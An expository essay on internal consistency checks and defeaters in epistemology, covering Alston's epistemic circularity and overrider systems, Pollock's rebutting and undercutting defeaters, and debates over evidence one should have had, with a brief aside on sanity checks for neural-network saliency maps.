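# Internal consistency checks and defeaters when no external validation exists

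## Sources of belief that can be tested only by relying on them

An internal consistency check tests a source of information against itself. A historian who has only one chronicle of a reign can still look for conflicting dates in it, and a surveyor who has measured the three angles of a triangular field can check whether they add up to 180 degrees. Neither needs to know the true dates or angles. Such checks matter most when nobody has an independent standard to compare the source with. Philosophers have long been interested in this situation because the human senses, taken together, seem to be in it. They call the reasons that a check can supply against a belief "defeaters". Machine learning researchers have encountered a narrower version of the problem in their tools for showing what a neural network relied on. Both fields ask which errors a source's own cross-checks can and cannot catch.

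A source is anything that regularly yields beliefs or readings, such as a sense, an instrument or a method of explanation. It is reliable if it tends to give mostly true outputs in the situations in which people normally use it. This adapts a definition that William Alston gave in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) for sources of belief such as sight and memory. Reliability in this sense is a tendency rather than a record of past results, so a new gauge may be reliable before anyone has read it, and a broken one may be right three times in a row by chance. The tendency only has to hold in ordinary conditions, so eyesight can be reliable even though it would mislead everyone in a world run by a deceiving demon.

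A driver who can push a dipstick into her tank can compare the fuel gauge with the actual level at full, at half and near empty, and count how often they agree. This is external validation, which means comparing a source's outputs with the truth as known independently of that source. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, describes a driver, Roxanne, who cannot see into her tank, cannot remember whether she filled it recently and has no information about the fuel level except the gauge. She can still carry out an internal check, which is a test that uses the source's own outputs, or beliefs built on them, and no independently known correct answers. If the gauge reads full and then, a minute later with the engine off, reads a quarter, at least one reading is wrong (barring a very fast leak), though she cannot tell which. If the gauge always reads a little too high,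 comparing its readings with one another will probably never reveal the error.

Whether a standard counts as external depends on which source is being tested. A driver can check a fuel gauge with a dipstick because the dipstick works independently of the gauge, but she still relies on her eyes to read the wet mark. If she wondered whether to trust her senses at all, she would learn nothing from dipping the tank, and it is hard to see what else she could do.

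### The goldfinch at the window

Alston worked through this harder case for sense perception, by which he meant everyone's habit of forming beliefs about their immediate surroundings from sensory experience. The simplest way to support the reliability of anything is to point to its record of success. Suppose someone looks out of the kitchen window in normal conditions and comes to believe that there is a goldfinch outside. To count this belief as a success, somebody has to find out whether the goldfinch is there, and the obvious way is to look. Bringing in more witnesses does not avoid relying on sense perception, because they look too.

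A camera could film the window all day with nobody present, but someone would still have to watch the film. If another instrument analysed the film and printed a result, someone would have to read the printout. However many devices are added, a person must eventually see or hear something. Alston also imagined an ecology as exact as the Newtonian mechanics that astronomers used to work out Neptune's existence and position before they had seen it. With such a science, someone might infer that the goldfinch was there without leaving their desk. They would still depend on perception, because ecologists would have needed observations to develop the theory, and the inference itself would need observed facts about the surroundings.

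Less direct arguments for the reliability of the senses also depend on the senses. People who rely on their senses predict events well and control them to a considerable degree, and independent observers mostly agree about what is in front of them. All this would be odd if the senses were usually wrong. But people check predictions by looking and learn what other observers think by listening to them.

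The track-record argument is a long list of premises followed by an inductive step. The first premise is that at time t1 one person formed the perceptual belief that p1, and p1 was true. The second is that at t2 another person formed the perceptual belief that p2, and p2 was true. The list continues through a large and carefully chosen sample. If, say, 97 per cent of the beliefs turn out true, the conclusion is that sense perception is reliable.

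Alston called this kind of argument epistemically circular, because it supports the reliability of a source with premises that one could accept only by relying on that source. Here, one has to rely on perception to accept the second half of each premise. The argument is not logically circular, because its conclusion is not among its premises, which concern goldfinches and trees and do not mention reliability. Alston described several signs of epistemic circularity. An arguer who asks himself why he should believe his premises has to answer that perception is reliable, and he will eventually have to give a persistent challenger the same answer. Someone who sincerely doubted perception would not accept the premises, so the argument could not rationally persuade him. The arguer relies on perception in practice, by proceeding as if his senses were reliable, and may never have put the thought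 into words.

Alston then called a source basic if every otherwise cogent argument for its reliability uses premises drawn from that source. He thought it plausible that sense perception, memory, introspection, and deductive and inductive reasoning are all basic. He added that he had not proved this, since he had examined only some familiar arguments. He left open the possibility that an argument from reason alone, like the one Descartes attempted in the *Meditations*, might succeed.

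### What a circular argument can still do

One would expect Alston to conclude that the track-record argument is worthless. He concluded that it can justify belief in the reliability of perception.

Alston held that an argument can justify a belief only if the person has justification for the premises, the premises support the conclusion, and the inference can give the conclusion justification it did not already have. An epistemically circular argument for the reliability of the senses would fail the last requirement if nobody could justifiably believe that there is a tree ahead without first being justified in believing that the senses are reliable. Alston denied that perceptual beliefs need this prior justification. On his view, a perceptual belief is justified when it rests on sensory experience in the usual way and the believer has no overriding reasons to the contrary. A child who sees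 a tree can therefore justifiably believe it is there without any justified opinion about the reliability of the senses. The premises can thus be justified first, and the conclusion can get its justification from them.

Alston defended this with a regress argument. Suppose that experience alone is not enough, and that one also needs a justified belief that experience of this sort is a good guide. One can then ask why this larger condition should be enough without a further justified belief that beliefs formed under it are generally true. The demands either go on for ever or stop somewhere, and if they may stop somewhere, Alston saw no reason why they should not stop with experience alone.

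Alston held that a ground justifies a belief only if forming such beliefs on such grounds is in fact reliable. The track-record argument therefore justifies its conclusion only if perception really is reliable, and someone who is unsure about that cannot settle it with the same argument. In a 1993 passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston compared this result to a stone offered instead of bread, because the same holds for gazing into a crystal ball: if it is reliable, its record can show that it is. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* (Lynch and Silva, 2016) reports that by 2006 he was writing that people who ask about reliability want to separate good sources from bad ones, and that epistemically circular arguments will not do this for them.

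Lynch and Silva illustrate this failure with an example. Susan and Sally look at the same lake. Susan believes that there is a lake. Whenever Sally has an experience as of a lake, she believes that there is no lake and that she is inside a simulation that is misleading her. She always acts as if the lake were there, so she comes to no harm. If each checks her past beliefs by her own method, each will find an excellent record. Yet the two methods contradict each other so widely that they cannot both be reliable. Susan's argument may well justify her belief, if Alston is right and her method is the reliable one, but Sally can answer any argument Susan offers with an equivalent one of her own.

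Other philosophers would reject even Alston's conditional result. Richard Fumerton, also quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought it so obvious that nobody can use perception to justify the reliability of perception that he considered any theory allowing this false. Bondy, in *Epistemic Circularity and Transmission Failure*, argues that the premises of such arguments fail to pass their justification on to the conclusion. Barnett defends a qualified version of the simpler view that one may trust a source only if one already has justification for believing it reliable. On that view, Roxanne's first mistake is believing the gauge on the first day, before she infers from its own record that it is reliable (which philosophers call bootstrapping).

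The stricter view has its own problem. If a source can give knowledge only to people who first know that it is reliable, they must have learned that from a second source, whose reliability they must have learned from a third. People have a limited number of sources, so they eventually return to one they have already used. Unless some knowledge of reliability needs no argument, nobody knows anything. That seems to me worse than Alston's result, and it is the main reason to take his result seriously even though it seems like a trick. The dispute matters less for finding errors, because it concerns whether Susan and Roxanne end up with justified beliefs. On either view, a clean record established by relying on the source itself does not distinguish a good source from a bad one.

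A person can be justified in trusting her senses, but Alston found that epistemic circularity prevents her from showing that she is while leaving no premise unexamined. Suppose she offers the track-record argument. She then has to show that she is justified in believing its premises, for instance that a tree stood in front of somebody at a certain time. For this she cites the principle that perceptual beliefs are justified when they rest on experience and nothing overrides them. Then she has to show that she is justified in accepting that principle. But if justification requires reliability, as Alston held, the principle already includes the claim that perception is reliable, which is the claim she set out to defend. Her argument is now logically circular and cannot support its conclusion, because the conclusion is also one of its premises.

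Alston called what she wanted "full reflective assurance". He argued that nobody can have it about any belief, because a search for support that starts from a non-basic source leads either to a basic source or back to one already relied on. He did not think this proved the sceptic right. People can be justified in a belief without having shown that they are, and his argument allows them to defend any particular belief they choose, though not all their beliefs at once. He compared this to tying a belief down as firmly as one likes without being able to tie down both the rope that holds it and the rope that holds that rope as well.

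### Never validated and not yet validated

If Alston is right, no one will ever validate sense perception as a whole from outside, but people can check parts of it. A person who sees a stick that looks bent in a pond can run her hand along it, and an optician can examine one person's eyesight with the help of another's. Alston conceded that someone who trusts her eyes about a typewriter may be assuming only that sight is reliable about such objects. But he replied that an argument for perception in general has to cover every sense and every kind of thing that people perceive, and that these small assumptions then add up to the assumption that perception as a whole is reliable.

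Roxanne's fuel gauge has not yet been validated, but it could be, because a mechanic could measure the fuel with a dipstick. The gauge is like sight in this way and unlike perception as a whole. Lynch and Silva note that whether an argument is epistemically circular for a particular thinker depends on how that thinker came by the premises. The same ten readings that leave Roxanne arguing in a circle would give the mechanic good evidence about the gauge's reliability if he had dipped the tank each time. In an intermediate case, the dipstick is too short to reach the bottom half of the tank, so the driver can validate only the upper half of the scale and must decide how far to trust the lower half. Until someone finds a longer dipstick, she depends on internal checks there as much as anyone who reflects on the senses, but she has a reason to look for one.

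Saliency maps can be partly tested without relying on them. A saliency map is an image that marks the parts of an input, usually a picture, on which a neural network supposedly relied. A doctor might use one to learn whether a network that reports tumours in X-rays is responding to the tissue or to a small cross that happens to appear at the bottom of every positive image. Nobody has a full answer key for such maps: "we have no knowledge of the 'correct' saliency maps", as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) puts it. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) explains that the right map depends on what the trained network in fact relies on, which nobody knows beforehand and which may be a shortcut that no human would expect. Researchers do not even agree on what the maps are for, according to *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen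 and colleagues, 2025). Domeniconi and colleagues made a partial answer key by pasting geometric shapes onto busy backgrounds that gave no clue to the right class. They trained networks that reached about 99 per cent accuracy on test images, and took the pixels of the shape as the correct map. This key covers only artificial images, and it may be slightly biased, since planted features that stand out to the eye may make the methods look better than they are, according to *Feature salience* (2026). Researchers can also inspect and overwrite a network's weights, the numbers that it acquired in training, whereas nobody can do anything similar to the senses as a whole. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones and looked at whether the maps changed.

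## Alston's overrider system: how a practice corrects its own outputs

People give up perceptual beliefs every day, usually because of other things they have perceived. Alston held that a perceptual belief is justified only if the believer has no overriding reasons against it. He therefore had to explain where such reasons come from, given that nobody can look for them without relying on perception. His explanation rests on the idea of a doxastic practice, a socially established way of forming and evaluating beliefs.

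### The parts of a doxastic practice

Alston, in *Religious Diversity and Perceptual Knowledge of God* (1988), describes a practice by its inputs, its outputs, and the functions that connect them. The inputs to sense perception are sensory experiences, and the inputs to deductive reasoning are beliefs the reasoner already holds. The outputs are always beliefs. Alston uses the term "input-output functions" for regular ways of going from a certain kind of input to a certain kind of belief. For example, someone who has the visual experience of a round red shape in a fruit bowl comes to believe that there is an apple in the bowl, and would do so again given the same experience. Calling this a "practice" does not imply that anyone chooses to do it.

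The functions that make up a practice can include faulty ones. Alston remarks that the deductive practice includes invalid inferences as well as valid ones, and he says in a note that a mostly reliable practice may contain an unreliable function.

The overrider system is the set of background beliefs and procedures people use to reject some of the beliefs a practice produces. A practice also has presuppositions. Anyone who forms beliefs by perception assumes that physical objects exist independently of experience and that the senses are generally reliable. Nobody can justify these assumptions from within the practice, because every use of it, including every check, relies on them.

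Alston built this account on the work of two older philosophers. Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scot, thought it arbitrary to trust reasoning while demanding proof that the senses are reliable. Alston (1995) cites this argument in *Reply to Critics* as "undue partiality". He took the idea of many different practices, each with its own standards, from Ludwig Wittgenstein. People learn these practices from those around them long before they can reflect on them. Unlike Wittgenstein, Alston thought that people could sensibly evaluate a practice from outside, and he denied that each practice has its own concept of truth, a view he called the easy way out. If "true" only meant "passes the tests of this practice", no false belief could pass them, and it would make no sense to ask which errors the tests miss.

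### An elephant behind the hedge

Beliefs formed through sense perception start with prima facie justification. Alston (1992) explains in *The autonomy of religious experience* that such a belief is justified without qualification if there are no sufficiently strong indications to the contrary. Even someone with a realistic enough hallucination of a blue object is prima facie justified in believing that a blue object is in front of him.

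Alston's 1988 paper mentions a person who seemed to see an elephant where there could not have been one. He might be walking home at dusk when he seems to see a huge grey animal behind his neighbour's hedge. He believes there is an elephant in the garden, just as he would believe he was seeing one if he had the same experience at a zoo. His belief is prima facie justified, even though he has not tested it.

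But he also believes that no elephants live wild in his country, that the nearest zoo is forty miles away, and that the only gate into the garden is too narrow for a cow. These are reasons to think there is no elephant. He also knows that people often mistake the size and shape of things in poor light, which is a reason to distrust this experience whatever is behind the hedge. In the terms of Alston's *Precis of Perceiving God* (1994), a belief's justification is rebutted by reasons to think the belief false, and undermined by reasons to think the experience does not indicate what it normally would. Together these reasons outweigh the experience, and the man gives up his belief. He may keep a more cautious one, for example that something large and grey is in the garden.

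Alston at first also counted facts the person could easily have discovered, such as a notice on the hedge about an exhibition of animal sculptures. He later said he could drop this addition without much damage.

The man's reasons all came largely from perception. He knows how narrow the gate is because he has walked through it. He knows where the zoo is from reading a map, which surveyors could only draw by looking at the land. He learned that dusk can mislead him by walking up to what looked like crouching figures and finding bushes, relying on the same eyes for the second look. He also needed memory and reasoning to apply all this to the elephant. More generally, Alston says the overrider system for sense perception uses a picture of the physical world that people have built by applying memory and reasoning to what they perceive.

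The man is therefore checking one perceptual belief against many others. This works well against an isolated error, which will probably conflict with the other beliefs if most of them are true. It does not help with an error that the other beliefs share. It can also remove a true belief if the others are out of date, as would have happened if a circus had taken down the fence at the back and put up its tent behind the hedge that afternoon.

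People also rely on perception when they decide which tests to use. Alston considers someone who reports a morel, an edible wild mushroom, at a certain spot in a forest. Other people can go and look, or put a piece of it under a microscope. If neither is possible, they can find out whether the person has good eyesight, observes carefully, can tell morels from other fungi, and was calm at the time. If fifty competent observers look in the right conditions and find nothing, people can be confident that there is no morel.

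But they can conclude this only because morels stay where they are, which people had to learn by observation. Anyone checking a report of an aeroplane over a house needs witnesses in other places, depending on the plane's speed and direction. Without experience, nobody could rule out that a real morel would be visible to everybody at once, wherever they stood. Alston therefore says that the practice "grades its own examinations", but they are still real examinations because a report can fail them.

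### Tests for a perception of God

Alston developed this theory to apply it to religion. His book *Perceiving God* (1991) argues that people who take themselves to be directly aware of God can be prima facie justified in certain beliefs, for instance that God is strengthening them or telling them something. He thought they form such beliefs within doxastic practices too. The overriders differ so much between religions that he had to recognise a separate practice for each major tradition, and he took the Christian one as his example. According to the *Precis*, established mystical communities test whether a report conforms to their doctrine and whether the experience leads to spiritual development and purity of life.

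The doctrinal test works much like the man's beliefs about elephants. Christians get a picture of God's nature and purposes from the Bible and church tradition, and they reject reports that conflict with it. Alston gives the example of someone who says that God told him to kill all the phenomenologists he can find. Practically all Christians would deny that this message came from God. Alston compares this to how people would dismiss a report that objects rose when released in still air.

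To apply the test of spiritual development, a community asks whether the person is gradually becoming what, according to its tradition, God wants people to be. Christians believe that God is chiefly concerned with making people fit for loving communion with him and with one another. They therefore expect someone who is really in contact with God to show the effects sooner or later. Alston calls this test highly defeasible, because other influences may hold back a person whose experiences are genuine. In both tests, as with the morel, people rely on beliefs about the subject matter, at least some of which they learned through the practice itself.

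The theologian Terrence Tilley objected to Alston that a body of doctrine can't correct a mistaken report until somebody applies it. In a passage Alston quotes in *Response to Critics* (1994), Tilley says that mainstream Christian practice looks unified only because Alston considered the sources of overriders and neglected the "mechanisms and institutional authorities" that make an overrider system effective. A Catholic and a Baptist may consult the same Bible, but different people will judge their visions. Tilley also complained that, without the institutions, each believer becomes the final judge of her own experiences.

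Alston had no serious objection to dividing Christian practice more finely. He thought there was no single right way to count practices, since people share them to different degrees, and that a theorist could draw the boundaries to suit the purpose. He rejected the charge of individualism because he had said more than once that a community will refuse a report that conflicts with its background beliefs, whatever the individual says. He had not explicitly discussed institutional authority, but he saw nothing in his account that ruled it out.

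That seems a fair defence of the theory, but it understates Tilley's point. Two churches could hold the same doctrines and catch different errors because only one of them investigates reported visions. This is also true of ordinary perception, where a witness's mistake about a car accident is more likely to come to light under cross-examination than in casual conversation. To know which errors a practice catches, one has to know who carries out its checks and how often, as well as which beliefs they use.

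Alston accepted one limit to his account, which he designed for periods of what he called "normal science", when everyone means to follow the established rules and background beliefs. People who break with their community's basic doctrines have no complete overrider system that they all accept, and for the time being each of them has to judge alone.

### Corrections from other practices

Alston thought that practices depend on one another in various ways, so a practice can be corrected from outside as well as from within. Someone who counts the chairs in three rows of seven and gets twenty-two will reject the count because of arithmetic. Someone who seems to see his brother across the street will doubt it if he remembers putting him on a plane that morning. Alston notes that Christians, too, used reasoning, sense perception and memory to build the body of doctrine from which their overriders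 come.

People can often also validate narrower practices externally, by checking their outputs against the facts. Alston's examples are telling the temperature from a mercury thermometer and recognising a wine's vintage by its taste. In both cases, there are other ways to find out the temperature or the year. People have to rely on a practice's own checks alone only when no other practice can provide information about the same subject.

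Introspection may be the one practice without an overrider system, according to a summary of *Perceiving God* on the secular website Internet Infidels. If a woman says that she feels excited, other people can test whether she understands the word and is generally a reliable reporter, but Alston holds that they have no further way to check her report. Sense perception has a very rich overrider system, to which reasoning and memory both contribute. People can use them to show that two perceptual beliefs conflict, but not to discover what is behind a hedge without relying on the senses at some point.

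### When a whole practice fails

Overriders remove particular beliefs, but Alston thought that a whole practice could also be disqualified. One ground is persistent and irremediable inconsistency in its outputs. At least one of two contradictory beliefs is false, so if half of a practice's outputs could be sorted into contradictory pairs, at least a quarter of all its outputs would be false, and we could know this without knowing which ones. Alston regarded consistency as a fair demand on any practice, because everyone who forms beliefs is trying to believe truths and avoid falsehoods.

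Alston tolerated occasional contradictions within a practice. When witnesses to a car accident contradict one another, nobody concludes that people should stop trusting their eyes. He even thought some inconsistency healthy, since it is often unclear which side is right and different people can then explore each. He wrote in the *Precis* that he did not know exactly how much is too much, but that contradictions are tolerable if they "do not overwhelm the enterprise". It is hard to see how he could have been more exact without first saying how reliable a practice has to be, and on that he was content to say that perceptual beliefs are, by and large, justified enough for our needs.

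Disagreement between people is harder to judge than contradiction within one person's beliefs. In *Religious Disagreements and Doxastic Practices* (1994), Robert Adams called Alston's theory the best general framework for epistemology he had seen, but he was unsure how far such disagreement should count against a practice, since philosophers can be exemplary at philosophy while disagreeing with each other. In *Reply to Commentators* (1994), Alston answered that nobody can reasonably claim that philosophy is a highly reliable way of forming beliefs when philosophers disagree so persistently. He said that if it is rational to engage in philosophy, it is rational despite the disagreement.

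Massive and persistent conflict with another practice is the other ground for disqualification. Alston recommended modifying one of the two practices if that would remove the conflict and preserve the practice's distinctive value. He thought this had happened repeatedly in religion. Otherwise he would keep the more firmly established practice, by which he meant the one that is more widely accepted, has a more definite structure, matters more in people's lives, has more of an innate basis, is harder to give up, and has principles that seem more obviously true.

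Most of these features show how deeply rooted a practice is, which may have little to do with how often its outputs are true. In the same paper, Alston argues that we have no reason to expect a practice everyone shares to be more reliable than one only some people engage in, so it is awkward for him to count wide acceptance in favour of one side. The rule makes more sense as advice about which practice to give up when we must give one up, though anyone who follows it may still keep the wrong one.

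### Is it rational to engage in an established practice?

Avoiding both kinds of inconsistency does not show that a practice is reliable, but Alston argued that it is rational to engage in the practice anyway. The only arguments that a basic practice is reliable are circular, and such arguments are easy to produce for every basic practice. Alston concluded that it would be arbitrary to accept some basic practices and reject others on these grounds. People cannot reject them all, because they cannot stop forming beliefs. That leaves accepting all the socially established ones provisionally, or, as he put it in 1992, treating them as "innocent until proven guilty".

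Alston argues that someone who engages in a practice is committed to regarding it as reliable. So if it is practically rational to engage in sense perception, it is also practically rational to regard sense perception as reliable and, if the other conditions for justification hold, as a source of justified beliefs.

Mullen argues in *Practical Rationality and Idiosyncratic Beliefs* that a practice can be practically rational in Alston's sense without being socially established, and that everyone who forms beliefs is prima facie practically rational. If so, Sally, who concludes that she is in a simulation whenever she seems to see a lake, starts with the same presumption of rationality as everyone else.

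Turri (2008), in *Practical and Epistemic Justification in Alston's Perceiving God*, objects to the move from engaging in a practice to regarding it as reliable. Practical rationality concerns what it makes sense to do, and epistemic rationality concerns believing truths and avoiding falsehoods. Alston admitted in his book that the practical rationality of a practice neither entails its reliability nor is evidence for it. He relied on a looser connection, illustrated by the statement "My car is in the garage, but I don't believe that it is". Both halves could be true, but nobody can sensibly assert them together. Alston thought it equally senseless to engage in a practice and refuse to admit that it is reliable when the question comes up.

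Turri argues that an outsider can sensibly grant that people have overwhelming practical reasons to engage in a practice and still doubt that it gives them true beliefs. For example, some people might take up a religion because it promises everlasting life and they cannot otherwise cope with the thought of death. Participants can have doubts as well. Turri imagines a man, Smith, whose practice requires him to believe in accordance with the evidence but also warns him that he has no evidence that doing so leads to the truth. Smith follows these rules and suspends judgement about whether his practice is reliable. According to Turri, Alston can establish at most that participants are practically rational in believing that their beliefs are epistemically justified, which has no bearing on whether the beliefs are likely to be true.

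Turri's objection does not depend on the comforting religion, which is not quite a fair example. Alston said his main goal was to have as high a proportion of true beliefs to false ones as possible, so a gain in happiness would not make a practice rational in his sense. Suppose instead that a hiker is lost in fog and has one map, which she cannot check. It is sensible for her to follow it, because she wants to find the right path and has nothing better to go on. She does not have to believe that the map is accurate, and she can keep an open mind about it as she follows it. The same seems true of someone who engages in an established practice for want of a better one.

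By 1995 Alston was himself inclined to drop the argument, for a different reason. He had written as if it gave him a neutral position from which to judge every practice. But knowing that a practice is socially established requires perception, memory and familiar kinds of inference. Alston proposed saying instead that people cannot appeal to anything beyond the practices to which they find themselves firmly committed. They can remove contradictions within and between these practices, and in extreme cases they may have to abandon one to keep the whole as coherent as possible. Internal checks therefore become more important, because looking for contradictions is most of what anyone can do to criticise a basic practice.

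### Particular beliefs and the practice behind them

Norman Kretzmann thought that Alston had lowered his standards. Alston had set out to show that certain beliefs about God are justified in a sense that makes them likely to be true, but he seemed to show only that it is sensible to keep forming them. Alston replied that this confused two levels. A particular perceptual belief can be justified in the full sense that requires likely truth, while the claim that perception is reliable has only the weaker support of the practical argument. The belief does not depend on that claim, since Alston's regress argument was meant to show that nobody first needs a justified view about whether a source is reliable. Another critic, Richard Gale, took Alston to be making the stronger claim that participants in a mystical practice are epistemically as well as practically justified in taking it to be reliable.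 Alston said he had not meant this and drew the same distinction.

Alston pointed out that the support for a practice often differs in kind from the support for beliefs within it. Someone who has seen many ravens, all black, has inductive support for the belief that ravens are black. But using induction to show that induction is reliable would be circular, so any support for that claim has to be of another kind.

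Alston conceded to Kretzmann that people can be justified in supposing that their beliefs are justified only if they are justified in supposing that the practice is reliable. Suppose the man at the hedge looks again and comes to believe that the grey shape is a boat under a tarpaulin. He checks the belief against everything he knows about his neighbour, the gate and the light, finds nothing against it, and keeps it. He could make exactly the same checks whether or not perception is reliable. If it is reliable, the belief is justified without qualification. If it isn't, the belief never had even prima facie justification, and finding no overriders hasn't given it any.

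## Defeaters: the kinds of reason an internal check can supply

The man at the hedge looked for reasons to doubt that he was seeing a boat and found none. Such a reason might have shown that the grey shape was not a boat, or only that the light was too poor for him to tell. The philosopher John Pollock made this distinction central to the theory of defeaters.

### Rebutting and undercutting

In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock (1994) starts from what he calls a prima facie reason, which creates a presumption in favour of a conclusion without logically entailing it. If a wall looks red to someone, she has a prima facie reason to believe it is red. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion. She would have one if a trustworthy decorator told her he had painted it white.

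An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the connection between the reason and the conclusion. In Pollock's example, someone learns that red lights are shining on an object and that such lights can make things that aren't red look red. She now has a reason to doubt that the object would look red only if it were red, but no reason to think it is some other colour, since red things look red under red light too.

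Pollock's two kinds correspond to Alston's rebutters and underminers, and the red lights are a clear example of an underminer. Alston was mainly concerned with perceptual experience, whereas Pollock's definitions cover any reason short of proof, including somebody's word. Pollock thought the two kinds covered every case of defeat. *Pollock's Conception of Defeasible Reasoning and the Criticism of Arguments* (2020) argues that they omit some important ways of attacking an argument.

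Conflicting outputs of one source rebut each other. Pollock imagines two equally reliable friends, one who says it is raining and one who says it is a fine day. He holds that someone with no other evidence should believe neither, and he calls this collective defeat. Roxanne is in the same position when her fuel gauge reads full and then, a minute later, a quarter full. Some artificial intelligence researchers thought a reasoner could pick a side at random, but Pollock replied that they had confused believing with acting. It makes sense to choose at random between two equally good picnic sites, but a doctor with equal evidence for two diseases should not pick one at random and treat it if the wrong treatment could do grave harm.

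A defeater can also weaken a justification without destroying it. Peter Graham and Lyons point out in *The Structure of Defeat* that Pollock's usual definition left no room for this, because it counted something as a defeater only if no reason for the belief remained. They propose that a defeater is a reason to think the belief false or one's reasons for it inadequate, and such reasons can be weak or strong.

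### One reading or every reading

Some defeaters concern a single output. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes a white wall that looks grey because the light is dim. Someone who discovers this stops believing that the wall is grey but still trusts her eyes. Other defeaters concern the source. Roxanne would have one if she learned that a wire had come loose behind the dashboard and that the needle on her fuel gauge now moved with the car's temperature. A reading might still be right by luck, but she would no longer have any reason to believe it. Some saliency maps barely changed when researchers randomised a network's weights, and this finding looks like an underminer of the same kind.

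An occasional mistake is not enough to discredit a source. Pollock supposes that colour vision is at most 99.9 per cent reliable. The chance of at least one error in 10,000 randomly selected colour judgements is then about 99.99 per cent. If that were reason enough to reject each of the 10,000, nobody could justifiably believe anything about colours, and the same argument would work against every imperfect source. Pollock concluded that the argument must contain a mistake. A source-level defeater has to show that the source errs too often, or that its outputs do not depend on what they are supposed to indicate.

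People can be good at removing bad outputs and still have no check that would reveal such a defeater. Suppose a clinic has a machine that measures potassium in blood. The technicians reject a reading if the sample is more than four hours old, if no living patient could have that level, or if a second run on the same sample gives a clearly different value. One night the sensor fails, and the machine starts printing the average of its last thousand results with a little random variation. Every reading is now plausible and repeated runs agree, so the technicians reject only the readings from old samples. They could discover the fault in a minute by running the machine with an empty tube, but their rules don't require it.

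An overrider system can hide the evidence against a practice. Webb (2015) argues in *The Justificatory Force of Religious Experience* that Alston's conditions would allow a practice with no connection to reality to count as rational if it gained adherents over time and had a system of defeaters that forced its outputs to be consistent. In an imaginary village, people look for lost goats in the places they see in dreams, and when two dreams disagree, everyone follows the older dreamer. The beliefs that survive this rule never contradict one another, so anyone who examines only those beliefs will find none of the persistent inconsistency that Alston thought could disqualify a practice. To find it, the villagers would have to count how often the dreams disagreed before they applied the rule, and they have little reason to do that if they only want their goats back.

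### Reasons one has and reasons one should have had

Graf (2025), in *The No Defeater Clause*, considers a man who believes his friend is in town and an unopened letter with important news about where she is, which may count against his belief. If the letter is on his desk, he could read it and perhaps should. If it is on a colleague's desk, he could read it but has no obligation to. If it is still at the post office, he cannot read it. The technicians' empty tube is like the letter on his desk, and an undetectable fault in the sensor would be like the letter at the post office.

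Philosophers have traditionally held that facts a person has no access to can prevent knowledge without removing justification. In a well-known example, someone looks at a real barn in a district that, unknown to him, is full of fake ones. His belief that there is a barn is true and he has good reason for it, but many philosophers deny that he knows it, because he could easily have been looking at a fake.

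Evidence that a person already has is different, because it can defeat her belief even if she ignores it. Jennifer Lackey describes Alice, whose otherwise reliable optometrist tells her, wrongly, that her eyesight is almost completely unreliable. Alice dismisses this for no good reason, then leaves, sees a car accident and believes what she sees. Nearly everyone agrees that her belief is unjustified. Lackey explains this by arguing that Alice ought to believe that her eyesight is unreliable, and she calls this missing belief a "normative defeater".

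Graham and Lyons object that this explanation is unnecessary and sometimes gives the wrong result. One caller tells a man indoors that it is raining, and another, equally trustworthy, tells him that it is not. His belief that it is raining is no longer justified, but he should suspend judgement rather than believe that it is dry. On their view, Alice's evidence from the optometrist counts against her belief directly, whatever else she ought to believe.

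Lackey also holds that a belief can act as a defeater even if it is itself unjustified, and Graham and Lyons list Michael Bergmann among the philosophers who agree. This view has some merit, since a woman who thinks her eyes are unreliable but goes on trusting them is irrational, wherever she got the idea. But if the idea is groundless, she could also become consistent by dropping it, and Graham and Lyons think she should. They compare someone who believes for no reason that a tank of piranhas is a hologram. Putting his hand in the tank would be consistent with that belief, but not sensible. Their reply seems right, and it means that an internal check has to supply a reason, so a technician's unfounded feeling that a machine is broken does not discredit its readings.

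The technicians who never tried the empty tube lack the evidence altogether. Sanford Goldberg (2017), in *Should have known*, argues that someone should have known a fact if other people could legitimately expect her to be in a position that required knowing it. Matheson, in *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations*, discusses Goldberg's example of a married couple, Jackie and Jill, who keep a shopping list on the fridge. Jackie goes to the market believing that they need only apples, because that was all the list said when she last read it three days ago. Jill has since added milk. Jill thinks that Jackie was careless and also had no right to her belief, and Goldberg agrees. He holds that the belief's justification is defeated because Jackie would have had evidence against it if she had done what Jill could legitimately expect.

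Jackie arguably already had such evidence, because she knew that the list often changes, so Goldberg offers a harder case. Minh, a lawyer, researched an area of law a year ago. The area rarely changes, and a trusted colleague has wrongly assured Minh that it has not changed since. Minh's evidence is good, but clients can expect a lawyer to check. Goldberg goes further in *On the Epistemic Significance of Evidence You Should Have Had* (2016), arguing that a belief can be no better justified than it would be on the evidence one has, and no better than if one also had all the evidence one should have had. On this view, Minh's good reasons for expecting no change are no excuse.

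Matheson thinks Minh's belief is justified in the sense that knowledge requires, because it fits the evidence Minh has. It lacks "robust justification", which also requires responsible inquiry. He supports this with the case of a football fan who turns off her phone and avoids the news so that she can watch a recorded match. A spiteful friend tells her the score. She now knows it despite having done all she could to avoid learning it, so knowledge does not require responsible inquiry. *Against normative defeat* (2021) likewise argues that people in Minh's position have lucky or undeserved justification rather than none.

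Another weakness of Goldberg's appeal to expectations is that it lets bad social norms affect whether a belief is justified, as Mona Simion's chapter *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance* points out. If everyone at the clinic thinks testing the machine is a waste of time, perhaps nobody expects the technicians to do it. In *Resistance to Evidence*, Simion instead defends an obligation to form and revise beliefs in line with the available evidence. Goldberg acknowledges in *Unpossessed evidence revisited* (2024) that his is a minority view. His best argument there concerns Gilbert Harman's 1973 thought experiments, in which people seem to lose knowledge because of evidence they do not have. Goldberg argues that we must either deny that this evidence affects their knowledge or accept that it does so by defeating their justification.

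Goldberg's and Matheson's accounts also differ on untested sources. Suppose the potassium machine was working all along. On Goldberg's account, the skipped test then defeated nothing, because it would have given the technicians no evidence against their readings. On Matheson's account, their beliefs still lacked robust justification. Matheson's assessment is more useful to someone deciding whether to run a test, because the technicians can already tell that they have not run it, but cannot tell whether there is a defeater to find until somebody tries the empty tube.

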